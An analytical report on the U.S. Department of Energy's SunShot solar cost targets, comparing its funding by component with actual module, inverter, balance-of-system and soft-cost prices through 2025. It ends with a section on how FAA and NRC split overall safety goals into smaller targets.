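The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) had two main programs for power electronics. ARPA-E ran Solar ADEPT, which was to make components cheaper and better with advanced materials. EERE ran the broader Solar Energy Grid Integration Systems – Advanced Concepts (SEGIS-AC) program. Inverters at the time disconnected from the grid whenever something went wrong. That is safe when there are few of them, but if solar supplies much of the power, a small disturbance could switch off many plants at once. DOE wanted inverters that stayed connected, helped control voltage and communicated with the utility. It also wanted their parts to be smaller, cheaper and more reliable.

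The eight SEGIS-AC awards in the U.S. Department of Energy's list total $25.9 million. Four of them, worth $16.6 million, are mainly about the grid. The University of Hawaii, for instance, received $6.1 million to test inverters that utilities could control. The other four, worth $9.3 million, are mainly about cheaper or more reliable equipment, such as Alencon's 100-megawatt central inverter and SolarBridge's small inverter for each module. So nearly two-thirds of the money went to features that don't help meet the 10-cent target and could even make an inverter more expensive.

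The program for BOS hardware, Extreme Balance of System Hardware Cost Reductions (BOS-X), had a similar mismatch. DOE awarded $42 million to nine projects, $30.3 million of it for solar roofing. Dow Chemical received $12.8 million for a roofing product with built-in cells and electronics. The cell manufacturer Solexel and the roofing company Owens Corning shared $13 million for solar shingles. Carlisle, another roofing company, received $4.6 million for cells on roofing membranes.

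Solar shingles replace ordinary ones, so they could save homeowners both materials and labour, but they don't help ground-mounted plants. Only two BOS-X projects clearly concerned such plants, one for trackers for concentrating photovoltaics and one for mounting hardware. Together they received $5.4 million. The workshop paper had given solar roofing and automated field construction equal prominence as ways to cut BOS costs, but the field machine modelled on a combine harvester was not among the winning projects.

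The roofing awards may have come in stages. The U.S. Department of Energy's January 2012 slides list only $7.6 million in federal funds for the same three projects.

No laboratory could do much about permits, so the Rooftop Solar Challenge paid local governments to change them. The call for applications, the U.S. Department of Energy's *SunShot Initiative* (2011), offered $12.5 million to teams that generally had to represent at least 500,000 people. It set the target in points. To be eligible for a second round, a team had to score at least 800 out of 1,000 on this scale:

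| Area | Points |
|---|---|
| Permitting process | 460 |
| Process for connecting to the grid | 110 |
| Technical and legal standards for connection | 100 |
| Net metering, or credit for power sent to the grid | 100 |
| Financing options | 150 |
| Planning and zoning | 80 |

Within permitting, the application and the waiting time were worth 110 points each, and the fee was worth 30. DOE scored each team by its lowest-scoring member, so one efficient city could not make up for a slow neighbour. It also warned that the points reflected what these teams could change, not how much each area mattered to the solar market.

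Points make sense for a city, which can shorten a form or speed up an inspection but can't set the price of a solar system. However, DOE had no formula for converting points into savings per watt. The best estimate came from solar companies, which thought that better permitting could save up to $1 per watt on a home system. If they were right, better permitting alone could achieve almost half of the planned $2.04 cut in soft costs. But the companies had an interest in blaming permits for their prices, and DOE could get the full saving only if thousands of other jurisdictions copied the winners.

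One soft-cost program did set its target in dollars. In 2012 the U.S. Department of Energy proposed prizes for the first three teams to install home systems for a total of $2 per watt, at a scale of about 1,000 homes. When it launched the $10 million SunShot Prize that September, the department instead required teams to install at least 6,000 rooftop systems with average soft costs of $1 per watt before subsidies. This was still 35 cents above the 2020 target, but it meant that a team could not win through falling module prices alone, without reducing its own costs.

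### Where the money went

The U.S. Department of Energy's 2014 portfolio lists the federal money awarded under each competitive call. The awards for fiscal years 2011 to 2013 total about $542 million, including $69 million for concentrating solar power. The next table divides the remaining $473 million by component and compares it with the planned cost cuts for a home system.

| Part | Awards | Share of awards | Share of planned cut |
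|---|---|---|---|
| Module | $264 million | 56% | 38% |
| Power electronics | $23 million | 5% | 7% |
| BOS hardware | $38 million | 8% | 6% |
| Soft costs | $73 million | 15% | 48% |
| Not tied to one part | $77 million | 16% | – |

The module row combines $87 million for photovoltaic research with $177 million for factories and suppliers. The power electronics row contains only SEGIS-AC because DOE's list does not include ARPA-E. The last row includes solar forecasting, the start-up programs, and Plug and Play, a $21 million effort to make a home system as easy to install as a household appliance.

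Soft costs thus made up nearly half of the planned cut but received less than a sixth of the money. DOE awarded about $1.6 million for each cent it hoped to take off the module and less than $400,000 for each cent of soft costs. The soft-cost share depends partly on how the programs are sorted. Counting Plug and Play and solar forecasting as soft-cost programs raises it to 21%. Also leaving out the PV Manufacturing Initiative, because its awards were so large, raises it to 28%. But $15 million of the soft-cost money was for training engineers to run the electric grid, which has little to do with the price of a home system.

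The list also omits the national laboratories, so it probably understates the gap. DOE said about half of its nearly $200 million photovoltaics portfolio went to NREL. Its laboratory agreements on solar finance and cost analysis came to only about $12 million.

The division of funding looks more reasonable for large plants. The module accounted for half of the planned cut from $3.40 to $1.00 per watt and power electronics for 5%, both close to their shares of the funding. BOS is still underfunded on this measure, with 23% of the awards for 45% of the cut.

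Spending the same amount for each cent of savings would not have made sense, because a pilot factory costs tens of millions of dollars, while DOE gave the company Clean Power Finance $3 million to build a database of permit rules. It would be more useful to know whether another $50 million would have lowered prices more if DOE had spent it on permits than on factories, but DOE does not seem to have published an estimate. The five criteria it used to judge new programs in 2014 included whether the problem was important and whether private companies would solve it anyway, but none covered how many cents per watt a program would save.

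DOE ended up favouring modules more than it had first planned. Its four funding calls in April 2011 offered $69 million for cells and $100 million for power electronics and BOS hardware. The awards that September came to $58 million and $68 million respectively, so the non-module programs had the larger cut. Factory programs then shifted the overall split toward modules.

The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) shifted its budgets towards soft costs over time. The second column of figures in the table gives the amount available after Congress had acted. All figures are in millions of dollars, and the later ones come from DOE's *Solar Energy Technologies FY14 Budget At-a-Glance*.

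| Subprogram | 2012 request | 2012 available | 2013 request | 2014 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photovoltaic research | 336.6 | 75.6 | 66.9 | 79.1 |
| Manufacturing | included above | 84.4 | 111.1 | 50.0 |
| Systems integration | 43.4 | 47.9 | 43.7 | 64.3 |
| Soft costs | 27.0 | 31.9 | 42.6 | 61.1 |
| Concentrating solar power | 50.0 | 44.9 | 45.7 | 90.1 |
| NREL facilities | – | – | – | 12.0 |
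| Total | 457.0 | 284.7 | 310.0 | 356.5 |

The share of requested funding for soft costs rose from 7% in the first request to 24% in the last, excluding concentrating solar power and NREL's facilities. The 2012 figure covers the whole Market Transformation subprogram, which also dealt with land for large plants, so the actual share for soft costs that year was below 7%.

In 2012, DOE received $172 million less than it had requested, and almost all of the shortfall was in funding for modules. Photovoltaic research and manufacturing together received $160 million, less than half of the request. Systems integration and soft costs each received slightly more than DOE had requested. The original plan had included $50 million for a "Module Performance Accelerator" to help companies close the gap between laboratory cells and factory modules, and another $50 million for manufacturing demonstrations.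 DOE had presented the accelerator as its path to modules at 50 cents per watt by the end of the decade.

### Goals that the dollar did not cover

Several programs did not fit the breakdown, and DOE struggled to place them in its charts. In June 2012, it listed Plug and Play and solar forecasting under BOS hardware. A later version of the chart moved the two programs to soft costs. That version also listed SEGIS-AC under both power electronics and BOS hardware. Forecasting fits neither of its categories very well, because it helps utilities prepare for clouds but doesn't make a solar plant cheaper to build.

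The same is true of most work on grid integration. DOE wanted the grid to be able to take 10% to 20% of its energy from solar. That ability would matter a lot if solar became cheap, but achieving it would not have lowered the price per watt.

The SunShot Incubator, which funded start-ups, appears under four of the chart's five savings. It took whatever good ideas companies brought to it. In September 2011 it funded four projects, two for concentrating solar power, one for an inverter and one for a device that detects dangerous electrical faults, but none for a module.

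The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) judged the Incubator mainly by the private investment that followed. In January 2012, it reported that $59 million in federal money since 2007 had attracted $1.6 billion. This is weak evidence of progress towards a dollar per watt, because DOE chose promising companies, some of which would have found investors without its help, and because a company can raise a lot of money without ever selling a cheap product.

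SunShot's largest goal other than price was American manufacturing. DOE listed global competitiveness alongside the 75% price cut as a basic premise of SunShot, and put the factory programs under the heading "PV Made in the USA". In 2010, China already had more than 50% of the module market, while the American share was 6% and falling. A module from China at 50 cents per watt would meet the price target as well as one from Ohio, so if price had been the only goal, DOE could have spent less on domestic factories and more on permitting.

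The two goals could also conflict, as the U.S. Department of Energy's account of BP Solar illustrates. In 2007 DOE supported the company's research into casting large single crystals of silicon, which is cheaper than pulling them slowly from a melt. A prototype reached 20% efficiency, better than many expensive wafers then in production. Under pressure from Chinese competitors, BP Solar closed its American operations before it could use the method in a factory. Chinese companies improved the technique and, by 2012, were close to using it in production. This was good news for the 50-cent module target, but DOE presented it as a warning about the consequences of inventing technology without manufacturing it domestically.

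## What happened to each component's price

Large U.S. solar plants now cost less than one dollar per watt in 2010 dollars, but the component prices do not match DOE's division of the target. Modules cost about half of their 50-cent target, and inverters about a fifth of their 10-cent target. Balance-of-system costs came close to their 40-cent target in 2021 but have since risen.

*Documenting 15 Years of Reductions in U.S. Solar Photovoltaic System Costs* (Ramasamy, Zuboy and colleagues, 2025) gives NREL's modelled price for each component from late 2009 to early 2024. NREL's analysts collect the costs of parts, labour and overhead from the industry, then add them up for a typical plant, in this case one with 100 megawatts of modules on trackers.

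Their figures are in 2024 dollars. U.S. consumer prices rose about 44% between 2010 and 2024, so multiplying by 0.695 converts them to 2010 dollars. For example, the 2024 plant price of $1.15 per watt becomes 80 cents (1.15 × 0.695). The factor is about 0.89 for 2017 dollars and 0.67 for late-2025 dollars. Using a different price index would change the results by a few per cent. The table is in 2010 cents per DC watt.

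| Component | Target | Late 2010 | Late 2012 | Early 2017 | Early 2021 | Early 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module | 50 | 191 | 68 | 31 | 28 | 24 | 18 |
| Power electronics | 10 | 29 | 16 | 6 | 3 | 2 | – |
| BOS | 40 | 189 | 143 | 63 | 44 | 54 | – |
| Total | 100 | 409 | 227 | 99 | 75 | 80 | 78 |

The late 2012 column comes from a DOE chart with no stated dollar year. If the chart uses 2012 dollars, the figures should be about 5% lower. The 2025 total is the modelled price in DOE's *Solar Photovoltaic System Cost Benchmarks*, $1.12 per watt in 2024 dollars. The 2025 module price is a market price from later that year, so subtracting it from the total would not give the cost of the rest of the plant.

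NREL changed its methods several times. Its models were fairly coarse until 2015 and covered more soft costs from 2017, and NREL replaced them with a new model in 2023. Small year-to-year changes in reported prices may therefore be due more to these changes in method than to changes in the market.

The modelled price can be checked against what developers say they spent, which Seel and colleagues collect. These figures include the cost of financing construction and upgrading the grid connection. The average for plants opened in 2024 was $1.22 per watt, or about 85 cents in 2010 dollars, only 5 cents above the modelled price. Plants of more than 250 megawatts cost 76 cents per watt in 2010 dollars, while those of 5 to 20 megawatts cost $1.13 and would have missed the target.

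Both kinds of price stopped falling around 2021 or 2022.

### The 2012 progress chart

A set of DOE slides, *Meeting the Nation's Energy Needs*, shows how far large plants had come by the end of 2012. The chart begins at $3.80 per watt in 2010, passes through $2.27, and ends at one dollar. The smaller figures printed on it add up to those totals only if the ones in the middle are price cuts instead of prices:

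| Component | 2010 price | Cut by late 2012 | Cut still needed | Goal | Share of cut done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module | $1.95 | $1.27 | $0.18 | $0.50 | 88% |
| BOS | $1.56 | $0.13 | $1.03 | $0.40 | 11% |
| Power electronics | $0.29 | $0.13 | $0.06 | $0.10 | 68% |
| Total | $3.80 | $1.53 | $1.27 | $1.00 | 55% |

The module price had thus fallen by most of the planned amount within two years, while the BOS price had barely begun to fall. But the 11% depends on DOE's starting price for BOS, which DOE had changed again. In January 2012, DOE had attributed $1.88 of the same $3.80 to BOS. In the later chart, it moved 32 cents of that to the other two components.

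BOS had achieved 30% of its targeted price cut and the module 85%, measured from the January starting prices. NREL's later series gives 35% and 93%. The 11% figure for BOS is therefore probably too low, but BOS was far behind on any of these figures.

### What DOE announced in 2017

The U.S. Department of Energy announced in *2020 Utility-Scale Solar Goal Achieved* (12 September 2017) that large plants had met the 6-cent target three years early. It had already committed in *Energy Department Announces More than 90% Achievement of 2020 SunShot Goal* (2016) to halving the cost again, to 3 cents, by 2030.

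The 6 cents was a modelled LCOE for a place with moderate sunshine. According to an explanation quoted in Digital Journal, the calculation used Kansas City as its example because reaching 6 cents there meant more than reaching it somewhere sunnier. RenewEconomy's *US solar plant costs fall another 30 per cent* gives a range across sites of 4.4 to 6.1 cents for plants with trackers and 5.0 to 6.6 cents for plants with fixed modules, without the federal tax credit.

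DOE could have announced that a plant cost one dollar per watt, but it did not. *U.S. Solar Photovoltaic System Cost Benchmark* (Fu, Feldman and colleagues, 2017) put a plant with fixed modules at $1.03 per watt in early 2017, in 2017 dollars. In 2010 dollars, that is 92 cents, and a plant with trackers cost 99 cents. By these modelled prices, large plants had met both versions of the goal.

The modelled price was somewhat low. It included a profit for the installer but left out the extra fee that developers commonly charged, which Fu and colleagues said varied too widely to model. It also used the spot price of modules in a single month, March 2017, when many developers were paying more under older contracts.

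A temporary drop in module prices also helped meet the target. NREL's module price fell from 59 cents per watt in early 2016 to 31 cents a year later, in 2010 dollars, then rose to 41 cents in early 2018. The module accounted for about 70% of the fall in the whole plant's price between 2016 and 2017. The 2018 total still met the target, at 99 cents per watt, because the rest of the plant had become cheaper by then.

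Cheaper financing, which required no improvement in solar technology, lowered the cost of electricity in cents per kilowatt-hour but not the system price in dollars per watt. In NREL's models of commercial rooftop systems, the return that investors required, after inflation, fell from 9% in 2010 to 6.9% in 2017, and the interest rate on debt fell from 5.5% to 4.8%.

Ramasamy and colleagues say the target was met in 2019, but their numbers fit 2017 better. Their LCOE for early 2017 is 7.1 cents in 2024 dollars, or 4.9 cents in 2010 dollars, which is well below the target. 2019 is the first year in which their figure is below 6 cents in 2024 dollars, so they may have compared it with a target not adjusted for inflation, although they say they made the adjustment.

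Home and business solar systems were further from their targets. DOE put the cost of their electricity in 2017 at 16 and 11 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 2020 targets of 10 and 8 cents. Fu and colleagues described the two sectors as 86% and 89% of the way to their goals. Those percentages measure how much of the reduction planned from 2010 had been achieved, so a home system could be 86% of the way to its goal while its electricity still cost 60% more than the target.

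Large plants' costs have stayed below the target since 2017. Using reported prices, Seel and colleagues estimated an LCOE of 6.0 cents without tax credits for plants that opened in 2024, up from 5.3 cents the year before, mainly because financing and construction had become more expensive. The 2024 estimate is about 4.2 cents in 2010 dollars.

Yet this did not make solar competitive with wholesale electricity, which was why DOE chose the one-dollar target. The electricity and reserve capacity that solar plants supplied in 2024 were worth an average of 3.2 cents per kilowatt-hour on the wholesale market, little more than half of what electricity from new plants cost without tax credits. Gas had become cheaper, and solar plants increasingly competed with one another at midday. In 2010 dollars, solar's value was about 2.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with the wholesale price of 5.72 cents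 that DOE had aimed at.

### The floors that silicon broke

In 2010, DOE staff estimated that the price of silicon modules would fall no lower than around 73 cents per watt, and that reaching even that price would require modules about 21.5% efficient. By the end of 2012, the price was lower than that, at 68 cents in DOE's chart and 60 cents in NREL's later series.

The modules that did this were ordinary. In Fu and colleagues' data from California, the average module installed in 2012 had an efficiency of a little over 14%, about the same as in 2010. The price has stayed below 73 cents ever since, so the glut in 2012 can't be the whole explanation, though that year alone would be a poor test of a floor if manufacturers were selling at a loss.

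Module prices reached the target of 50 cents per watt between early 2016 and early 2017. Lushetsky had told the 2010 workshop that a 50-cent silicon module might take until 2030. DOE staff had said that such a module would need an efficiency above 25%, but the module in the 2017 benchmark was 17.5% efficient. DOE's benchmark module reached 21.9% only in 2025, when modules sold for far less than 50 cents per watt.

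DOE's error is clearer in dollars per square metre. The 2017 module, at 31 cents per watt and 17.5% efficiency, sold for about $54 per square metre in 2010 dollars, which covered materials, labour, factory and profit. In 2010, DOE staff had allowed $68 per square metre for the materials alone.

| Silicon module | Efficiency | Price per watt (2010 dollars) | Price per square metre (2010 dollars) |
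|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, workshop paper | 14.4% | $1.70 | $245 |
| Early 2017 | 17.5% | $0.31 | $54 |
| Early 2024 | 20.6% | $0.24 | $50 |

Between 2010 and 2024, the module price per watt fell by a factor of seven, as the price per square metre fell by a factor of almost five and efficiency rose by a factor of 1.4. On a proportional scale, cheaper manufacturing accounts for about four-fifths of the fall and efficiency for one-fifth. DOE staff had treated efficiency as the main way to lower the price, but the price per square metre could fall much further than they thought.

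The 2012 *Vision Study* had better data but also underestimated how far gradual improvement would lower prices. It projected that on this evolutionary path, a typical silicon module would sell for $1.01 per watt in 2020 and a whole plant for $1.70 to $1.90 per watt. NREL's benchmarks for early 2020, adjusted to the same dollar year as the study, are $0.35 per watt for the module and $0.86 per watt for the plant. Silicon still dominated the market, so DOE was wrong to claim that gradual improvement of existing technology could not reach one dollar per watt.

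The price of cadmium telluride modules must also have fallen below its 63-cent floor, though NREL's series doesn't list it separately. Thin films, mostly cadmium telluride, made up about a fifth of the capacity of new large plants in 2024. Developers would hardly have bought so many at 63 cents when silicon cost 24 cents.

### Did balance of system reach 40 cents?

In NREL's series for plants with trackers, the balance-of-system price did not fall to its target. It was lowest in early 2021, at 44 cents per watt, made up of 17 cents for hardware, 9 for labour and 18 for other soft costs. By early 2024 the total had risen to 54 cents.

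The official target was for plants with fixed modules, which need simpler racks. In early 2017, such a plant cost about 7 cents per watt less than one with trackers. If the difference was still at least 4 cents in 2021, a plant with fixed modules briefly met the BOS target. But by then developers were rapidly switching to trackers, because the extra electricity was worth more than the extra steel cost. In 2024, 99% of new large-scale capacity used trackers, and Seel and colleagues found that plants with fixed modules cost more per watt than plants with trackers, since developers now use fixed modules mainly on difficult sites.

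BOS missed its price target mostly because DOE had underestimated the starting price. The workshop paper called for a 73% cut, and the modelled price fell by 72% between late 2010 and early 2024. But the paper started from $1.48 per watt, while NREL's later series starts from $1.89. A 72% cut from $1.48 would have brought the price to 41 cents, close to the target.

BOS costs fell by $1.35 per watt between 2010 and 2024. More efficient modules contributed to this, because they needed about 30% less area per watt by 2024. But they would have saved only 56 cents even if every BOS cost had shrunk with the area. At least 79 cents therefore came from other changes, such as larger projects, more experienced builders and cheaper hardware, although DOE staff had claimed that no meaningful cut in BOS was possible without more efficient modules.

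The 2010 RMI workshop's estimate was more accurate. It was 60 to 90 cents, including the inverter, in less than five years. NREL's figure was $1.17 in early 2015 and 80 cents in early 2016, so the estimate was about a year off.

Ramasamy and colleagues link the increase since 2021 to supply problems and labour shortages after the pandemic, more expensive land, the cost of grid-connection studies, and stricter requirements for civil works. Some of the increase may come from NREL's new cost model. The labour figure rose by almost 80% between 2022 and 2023, when NREL introduced the model, and builders' wages did not rise nearly as much.

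The power electronics target was the easiest for DOE to meet. Inverters cost about 10 cents per watt by early 2015 and 6 cents by early 2017. Part of the drop came from how developers size their plants. In 2017 an inverter cost 8 cents per AC watt, but plants had 1.3 watts of modules for each watt of inverter, which brought the cost down to 6 cents per DC watt. Even at 8 cents, inverters would have met the target.

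Upkeep, which was left out of the division of the one-dollar target, is harder to judge. DOE staff wanted its cost to fall by 77%, from 1.3 to 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. Seel and colleagues report that the median for utility-owned plants also fell by 77%, from 2.2 cents in 2012 to 0.5 cents (about 0.35 cents in 2010 dollars) in 2024. Their figures exclude property tax, insurance and payments for land. DOE's benchmark for 2025, which includes them, is $20 per kilowatt a year. For a plant that produces 1,660 kilowatt-hours per kilowatt a year, that is 1.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about 0.8 cents in 2010 dollars.

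### Home systems

DOE set a separate soft-cost target for residential systems, so the residential figures show more clearly where the savings stopped. The table compares DOE's 2010 prices and targets with NREL's benchmark for early 2024, converted to 2010 dollars.

| Part of a home system | 2010 | Target | Early 2024 | Share of planned cut done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module | $2.15 | $0.54 | $0.28 | 116% |
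| Power electronics | $0.42 | $0.12 | $0.26 | 54% |
| BOS hardware | $0.46 | $0.19 | $0.43 | 11% |
| Soft costs | $2.69 | $0.65 | $1.29 | 69% |
| Total | $5.71 | $1.50 | $2.26 | 82% |

Soft costs fell by more than half but are still twice their target. They account for most of the 76 cents by which the home system exceeds its $1.50 goal. DOE's benchmark for early 2025 is lower, at $2.05, but still well above that goal.

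Power electronics missed their price target partly because NREL has assumed since 2022 that every home system has a small inverter on each module. These inverters cost more than a central one but meet fire-safety rules without extra equipment.

Falling soft costs did help lower system prices for a time. Module prices hardly moved between 2012 and 2014, yet rooftop systems kept getting cheaper, and Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Distributed Solar Prices Fell 10 to 20 Percent in 2014* attributed the later savings to soft costs. The decline did not continue in NREL's series, where soft costs including labour were slightly higher in early 2017 than two years before, although NREL had just started counting items it had previously left out.

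### American and world module prices

In the third quarter of 2025, modules cost about 27 cents per watt in the United States, roughly three times the world price of 9 cents, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. The department attributed the split between the two markets to tariffs and other trade restrictions. In 2010 dollars, the world price is about 6 cents, roughly an eighth of SunShot's module target.

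The American price has since risen a little. TaiyangNews' *Anza*, citing data from a company that tracks module sales, gives a median of 28.5 cents between November 2025 and February 2026, up from 26 cents in March 2025.

If the builder of NREL's 2024 plant could have bought modules at that year's world price of 10 cents, the plant would have cost 90 cents per watt (about 63 cents in 2010 dollars) instead of $1.15. *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010* (Kizhakedath, 2026) reports International Renewable Energy Agency figures showing that the worldwide cost of large projects fell in 2025 for the 15th year running. For the United States, Seel and colleagues report a 73% fall, measured per AC watt, with no further decline since 2022.

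American prices are high partly because of DOE's other goal for SunShot, domestic manufacturing. U.S. factories made 15.7 gigawatts of modules in the first half of 2025, more than five times as much as two years earlier. The tariffs and a tax credit of 7 cents per watt helped them. The modules in DOE's 2025 benchmark are also made in U.S. factories, but their cells come from Southeast Asia.

### Why prices fell

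DOE and NREL agree that modules were the main reason prices fell. DOE's *Energy Department Announces Achievement of SunShot Goal* (2017) called low module prices the primary driver and soft costs "more stubborn". According to NREL, Ran Fu, who led the 2017 benchmark, also cited stronger market competition. Modules account for 51% of the fall in the price of a large plant between late 2010 and early 2024, BOS for 41% and inverters for 8%.

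To explain why modules became cheap, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the Causes of Cost Reduction in Photovoltaic Modules*, modeled manufacturing cost and calculated how much each variable, such as efficiency, silicon price or factory size, had contributed to its fall since 1980. Rising efficiency contributed the most, accounting for almost a quarter of the fall up to 2012. They then grouped the changes by what had caused them. Public and private research was the largest cause over the whole period, but after 2001 larger factories became nearly as important. They concluded that policies to expand the market had played a key part, because a growing market paid for both the factories and much of the private research.

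Their study ends in 2012, so it covers the first collapse in module prices after SunShot's launch but not the second, in 2016. The smaller role of efficiency after 2010 fits their finding that scale had become more important.

Gregory Nemet's *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (2019) credits several countries for the fall in solar prices. American research produced the early technology, Japan supported niche markets, Germany's subsidies created mass demand, and Chinese companies built the factories to meet it. On this account, no government could have made solar cheap alone, and most of the American contribution came decades before SunShot.

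The growth of world solar capacity allows a rough check on how much scale lowered module prices. Capacity rose from about 40 gigawatts in 2010 to 2,393 in 2025, almost six doublings. An old rule of thumb, named after Dick Swanson of SunPower, is that module prices fall by about 20% each time the industry's cumulative output doubles. At that rate, six doublings would cut the price from $1.70 a watt to about 45 cents, and modules would have reached the SunShot target by about 2024. Actual prices reached it seven years sooner, so the rule omits a good deal, including Chinese industrial policy, cheaper purified silicon and fierce competition.

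Klemun, Kavlak and colleagues (2023) extended this kind of analysis to whole systems in *Mechanisms of Hardware and Soft Technology Evolution and the Implications for Solar Energy Cost Trends*. They separated soft costs from "soft technology", meaning the skills, procedures and rules involved in building a system. Soft costs had fallen largely because hardware had improved. More efficient modules, for instance, need less labour per watt. Soft technology had changed little. This suggests that part of the 69% in the home table came from better modules rather than easier permits.

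### How much of this was SunShot?

SunShot did not cause the first and largest fall in module prices. DOE announced its main research awards in September 2011. By the end of that year, NREL's module price had already dropped from $1.91 to $0.99 per watt in 2010 dollars, about 65% of the way to the target. Research takes years to change what a factory makes, and DOE estimated that its next-generation cells were 7 to 10 years from the market.

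Some of the awards came early enough to have contributed to the later fall, from about 60 cents in late 2012 to 31 cents in early 2017. But most of the world's modules came from Asian factories, where manufacturers were improving ordinary silicon cells. PERC, the cell design that NREL adopted for its benchmark in 2019, goes back to Australian university research in the 1980s. American grants may have sped up some of these improvements, but the grants were small compared with what Chinese manufacturers invested and German electricity customers paid.

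SunShot had a better opportunity to affect BOS and soft costs, because permits, installation crews and grid rules are local. These parts also received the least money and missed their targets. More money might not have helped, since soft costs may be harder to reduce. BOS for large plants became cheaper without much help from the program, whose BOS hardware awards went mostly to solar roofing.

In its 2017 announcements, DOE credited the industry's progress to its own "help" and "support" but did not estimate how much of the fall in price SunShot had caused. Such an estimate would require a comparison with what would have happened without SunShot. An evaluator could compare the later costs and sales of companies that narrowly won awards with those of companies that narrowly missed them. This could show whether the grants helped their recipients, but not whether they lowered the price of solar,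 because a company with a cheaper process can sell its modules at the market price and keep the difference.

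## How nuclear and aviation safety goals are divided into smaller targets

The three component targets for a solar plant added up to a dollar per watt because the buyer pays for every part. Safety regulators have also divided overall goals into smaller targets, but risks don't always add up the way prices do.

### Adding, multiplying and the weakest part

The total risk from several small, independent hazards is approximately the sum of their individual risks. Suppose a machine can fail in three unrelated ways, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year, and any one of them would destroy it. Its chance of surviving the year is 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999, or 99.7003%, so the risk of losing it is 0.2997%, almost exactly the sum of 0.3%. Adding is inaccurate for large probabilities. Three independent risks of 30% add up to 90%, but the chance that at least one occurs is 66%.

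Layers of protection work differently, because an accident happens only if all of them fail. If a sprinkler and a fire door each fail in 1 fire out of 100, multiplying the two probabilities gives 1 fire out of 10,000 in which both fail. Multiplying is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that a failed sprinkler doesn't make a failed door more likely.

Some systems are only as safe as their weakest part. A chain, for example, breaks at its weakest link. Strengthening the other parts doesn't make the system safer, so the safety target can't be divided among the parts, and each part has to meet it in full.

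| How two parts combine | Risk if each part fails 1% of the time | Target for each part if the goal is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Separate hazards, either of which causes an accident | about 2% | 0.5% |
| Independent layers, both of which must fail | 0.01% | 10% |
| The weakest part decides | 1% | 1% |

Airplanes and reactors combine the first two patterns. The risks from their many hazards add, while the failure probabilities of the several layers of protection against each hazard multiply.

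### One in a billion per flight hour

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American airliners, uses a target that goes back to British regulators' work on Concorde in the 1960s. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular for airplane manufacturers, gives the derivation:

- Severe accidents from all causes happened about once per million flight hours.
- Roughly 10% of them came from the design of the airplane's systems, so the limit for systems was one per 10 million hours.
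- Regulators assumed that an airplane had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, or one per billion hours.

A failure condition is a state of the whole airplane, such as the loss of all flight controls, and many combinations of broken parts can cause it.

The original Concorde standard limited only the total risk. Engineers had to analyse every hazard and add up the results before anyone could tell whether an airplane met the limit, and the British regulators found this onerous and somewhat impractical. Giving each condition a fixed share of the total let engineers check one condition at a time. The FAA adopted this approach in 1982.

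The assumed number of catastrophic failure conditions, 100, was arbitrary, and the total risk depends on it. An airplane with 300 such conditions, each exactly at its permitted limit, would have three times the intended risk. DOE did not have this problem when it divided the one-dollar-per-watt price, because it knew how many components there were.

Testing can't show that a system meets the limit, because a fleet of 1,000 airplanes that each flew 3,000 hours a year would need more than 300 years to accumulate a billion hours. Engineers therefore calculate the risk from the failure rates of individual parts. They list the combinations of failures that could cause a condition, multiply the probabilities within each combination, and add up the results.

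The FAA works through an example with seven combinations of failures and a flight of two and a half hours. In one combination, the main part fails once per 10 million hours, and its backup can fail without anyone noticing. The backup fails four times per million hours, and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, so the chance that it has already failed can reach 0.4%. Multiplying that by the chance that the main part fails during the flight gives one in a billion per flight. The seven combinations add up to about 2.2 per billion flights, or 0.9 per billion flight hours.

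That total is within the limit, but the design still fails because the FAA also limits the individual layers. The chance that a hidden failure is present must not exceed 1 in 1,000, and the backup in this example is at 4 in 1,000. Checking the backup every 250 hours would bring it within this limit. Once a hidden failure has occurred, the chance of a further failure that would cause the accident must be no more than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. These limits prevent a manufacturer from using a main part with a very low calculated failure rate to compensate for a backup that is often broken.

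The FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is. The only exceptions are failures that any experienced person would agree won't happen, and a manufacturer can't use probabilities to argue for an exception.

### From deaths near a reactor to damage in its core

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started from the risk to people living near a plant. Its 1986 policy says that nuclear power should add no significant risk to their lives, and it defines this with two limits. For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer. The commissioners thought that people living nearby would have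 no special reason to worry at this level, though many in the industry had wanted 1%.

These objectives are hard to apply to a particular plant, since the number of deaths depends on the weather, the population and how quickly people leave. NRC staff therefore looked for limits on what happens inside the plant. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in August 2025, the 1986 policy suggested that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once per million reactor-years, but did not define the term. The staff worked on a definition until 1993, when they gave up because they concluded that any definition would make this limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the objectives it was meant to serve.

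A 1997 analysis worked backwards from the objective for prompt deaths, using existing risk studies to estimate how rare a release had to be to meet it. Counting only releases that occurred before people nearby could evacuate, the estimated limit was one per 100,000 reactor-years.

| What the limit covers | Limit |
|---|---|
| Prompt death, average person within 1 mile | 5 in 10 million per year |
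| Fatal cancer, average person within 10 miles | 2 in 1 million per year |
| Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| Large early release | 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year |

The figures for deaths come from an industry method that the NRC endorsed, with clarifications, in 2020. They are consistent with the release limit if a large early release would kill no more than 1 in 20 people within a mile, because 1 in 100,000 times 1 in 20 is 5 in 10 million.

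The two plant limits correspond to two layers of protection. Cooling systems are supposed to prevent core damage, and if they fail, the containment building is supposed to hold in the radioactive material. If core damage happens once per 10,000 reactor-years and the containment fails in one of ten such accidents, a large release happens once per 100,000 reactor-years.

The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had proposed such a split in 1980. It doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that core damage was much rarer than 1 in 10,000, given earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures. Requiring a second layer of protection could lower the overall probability without anyone having to prove that core damage itself was that rare.

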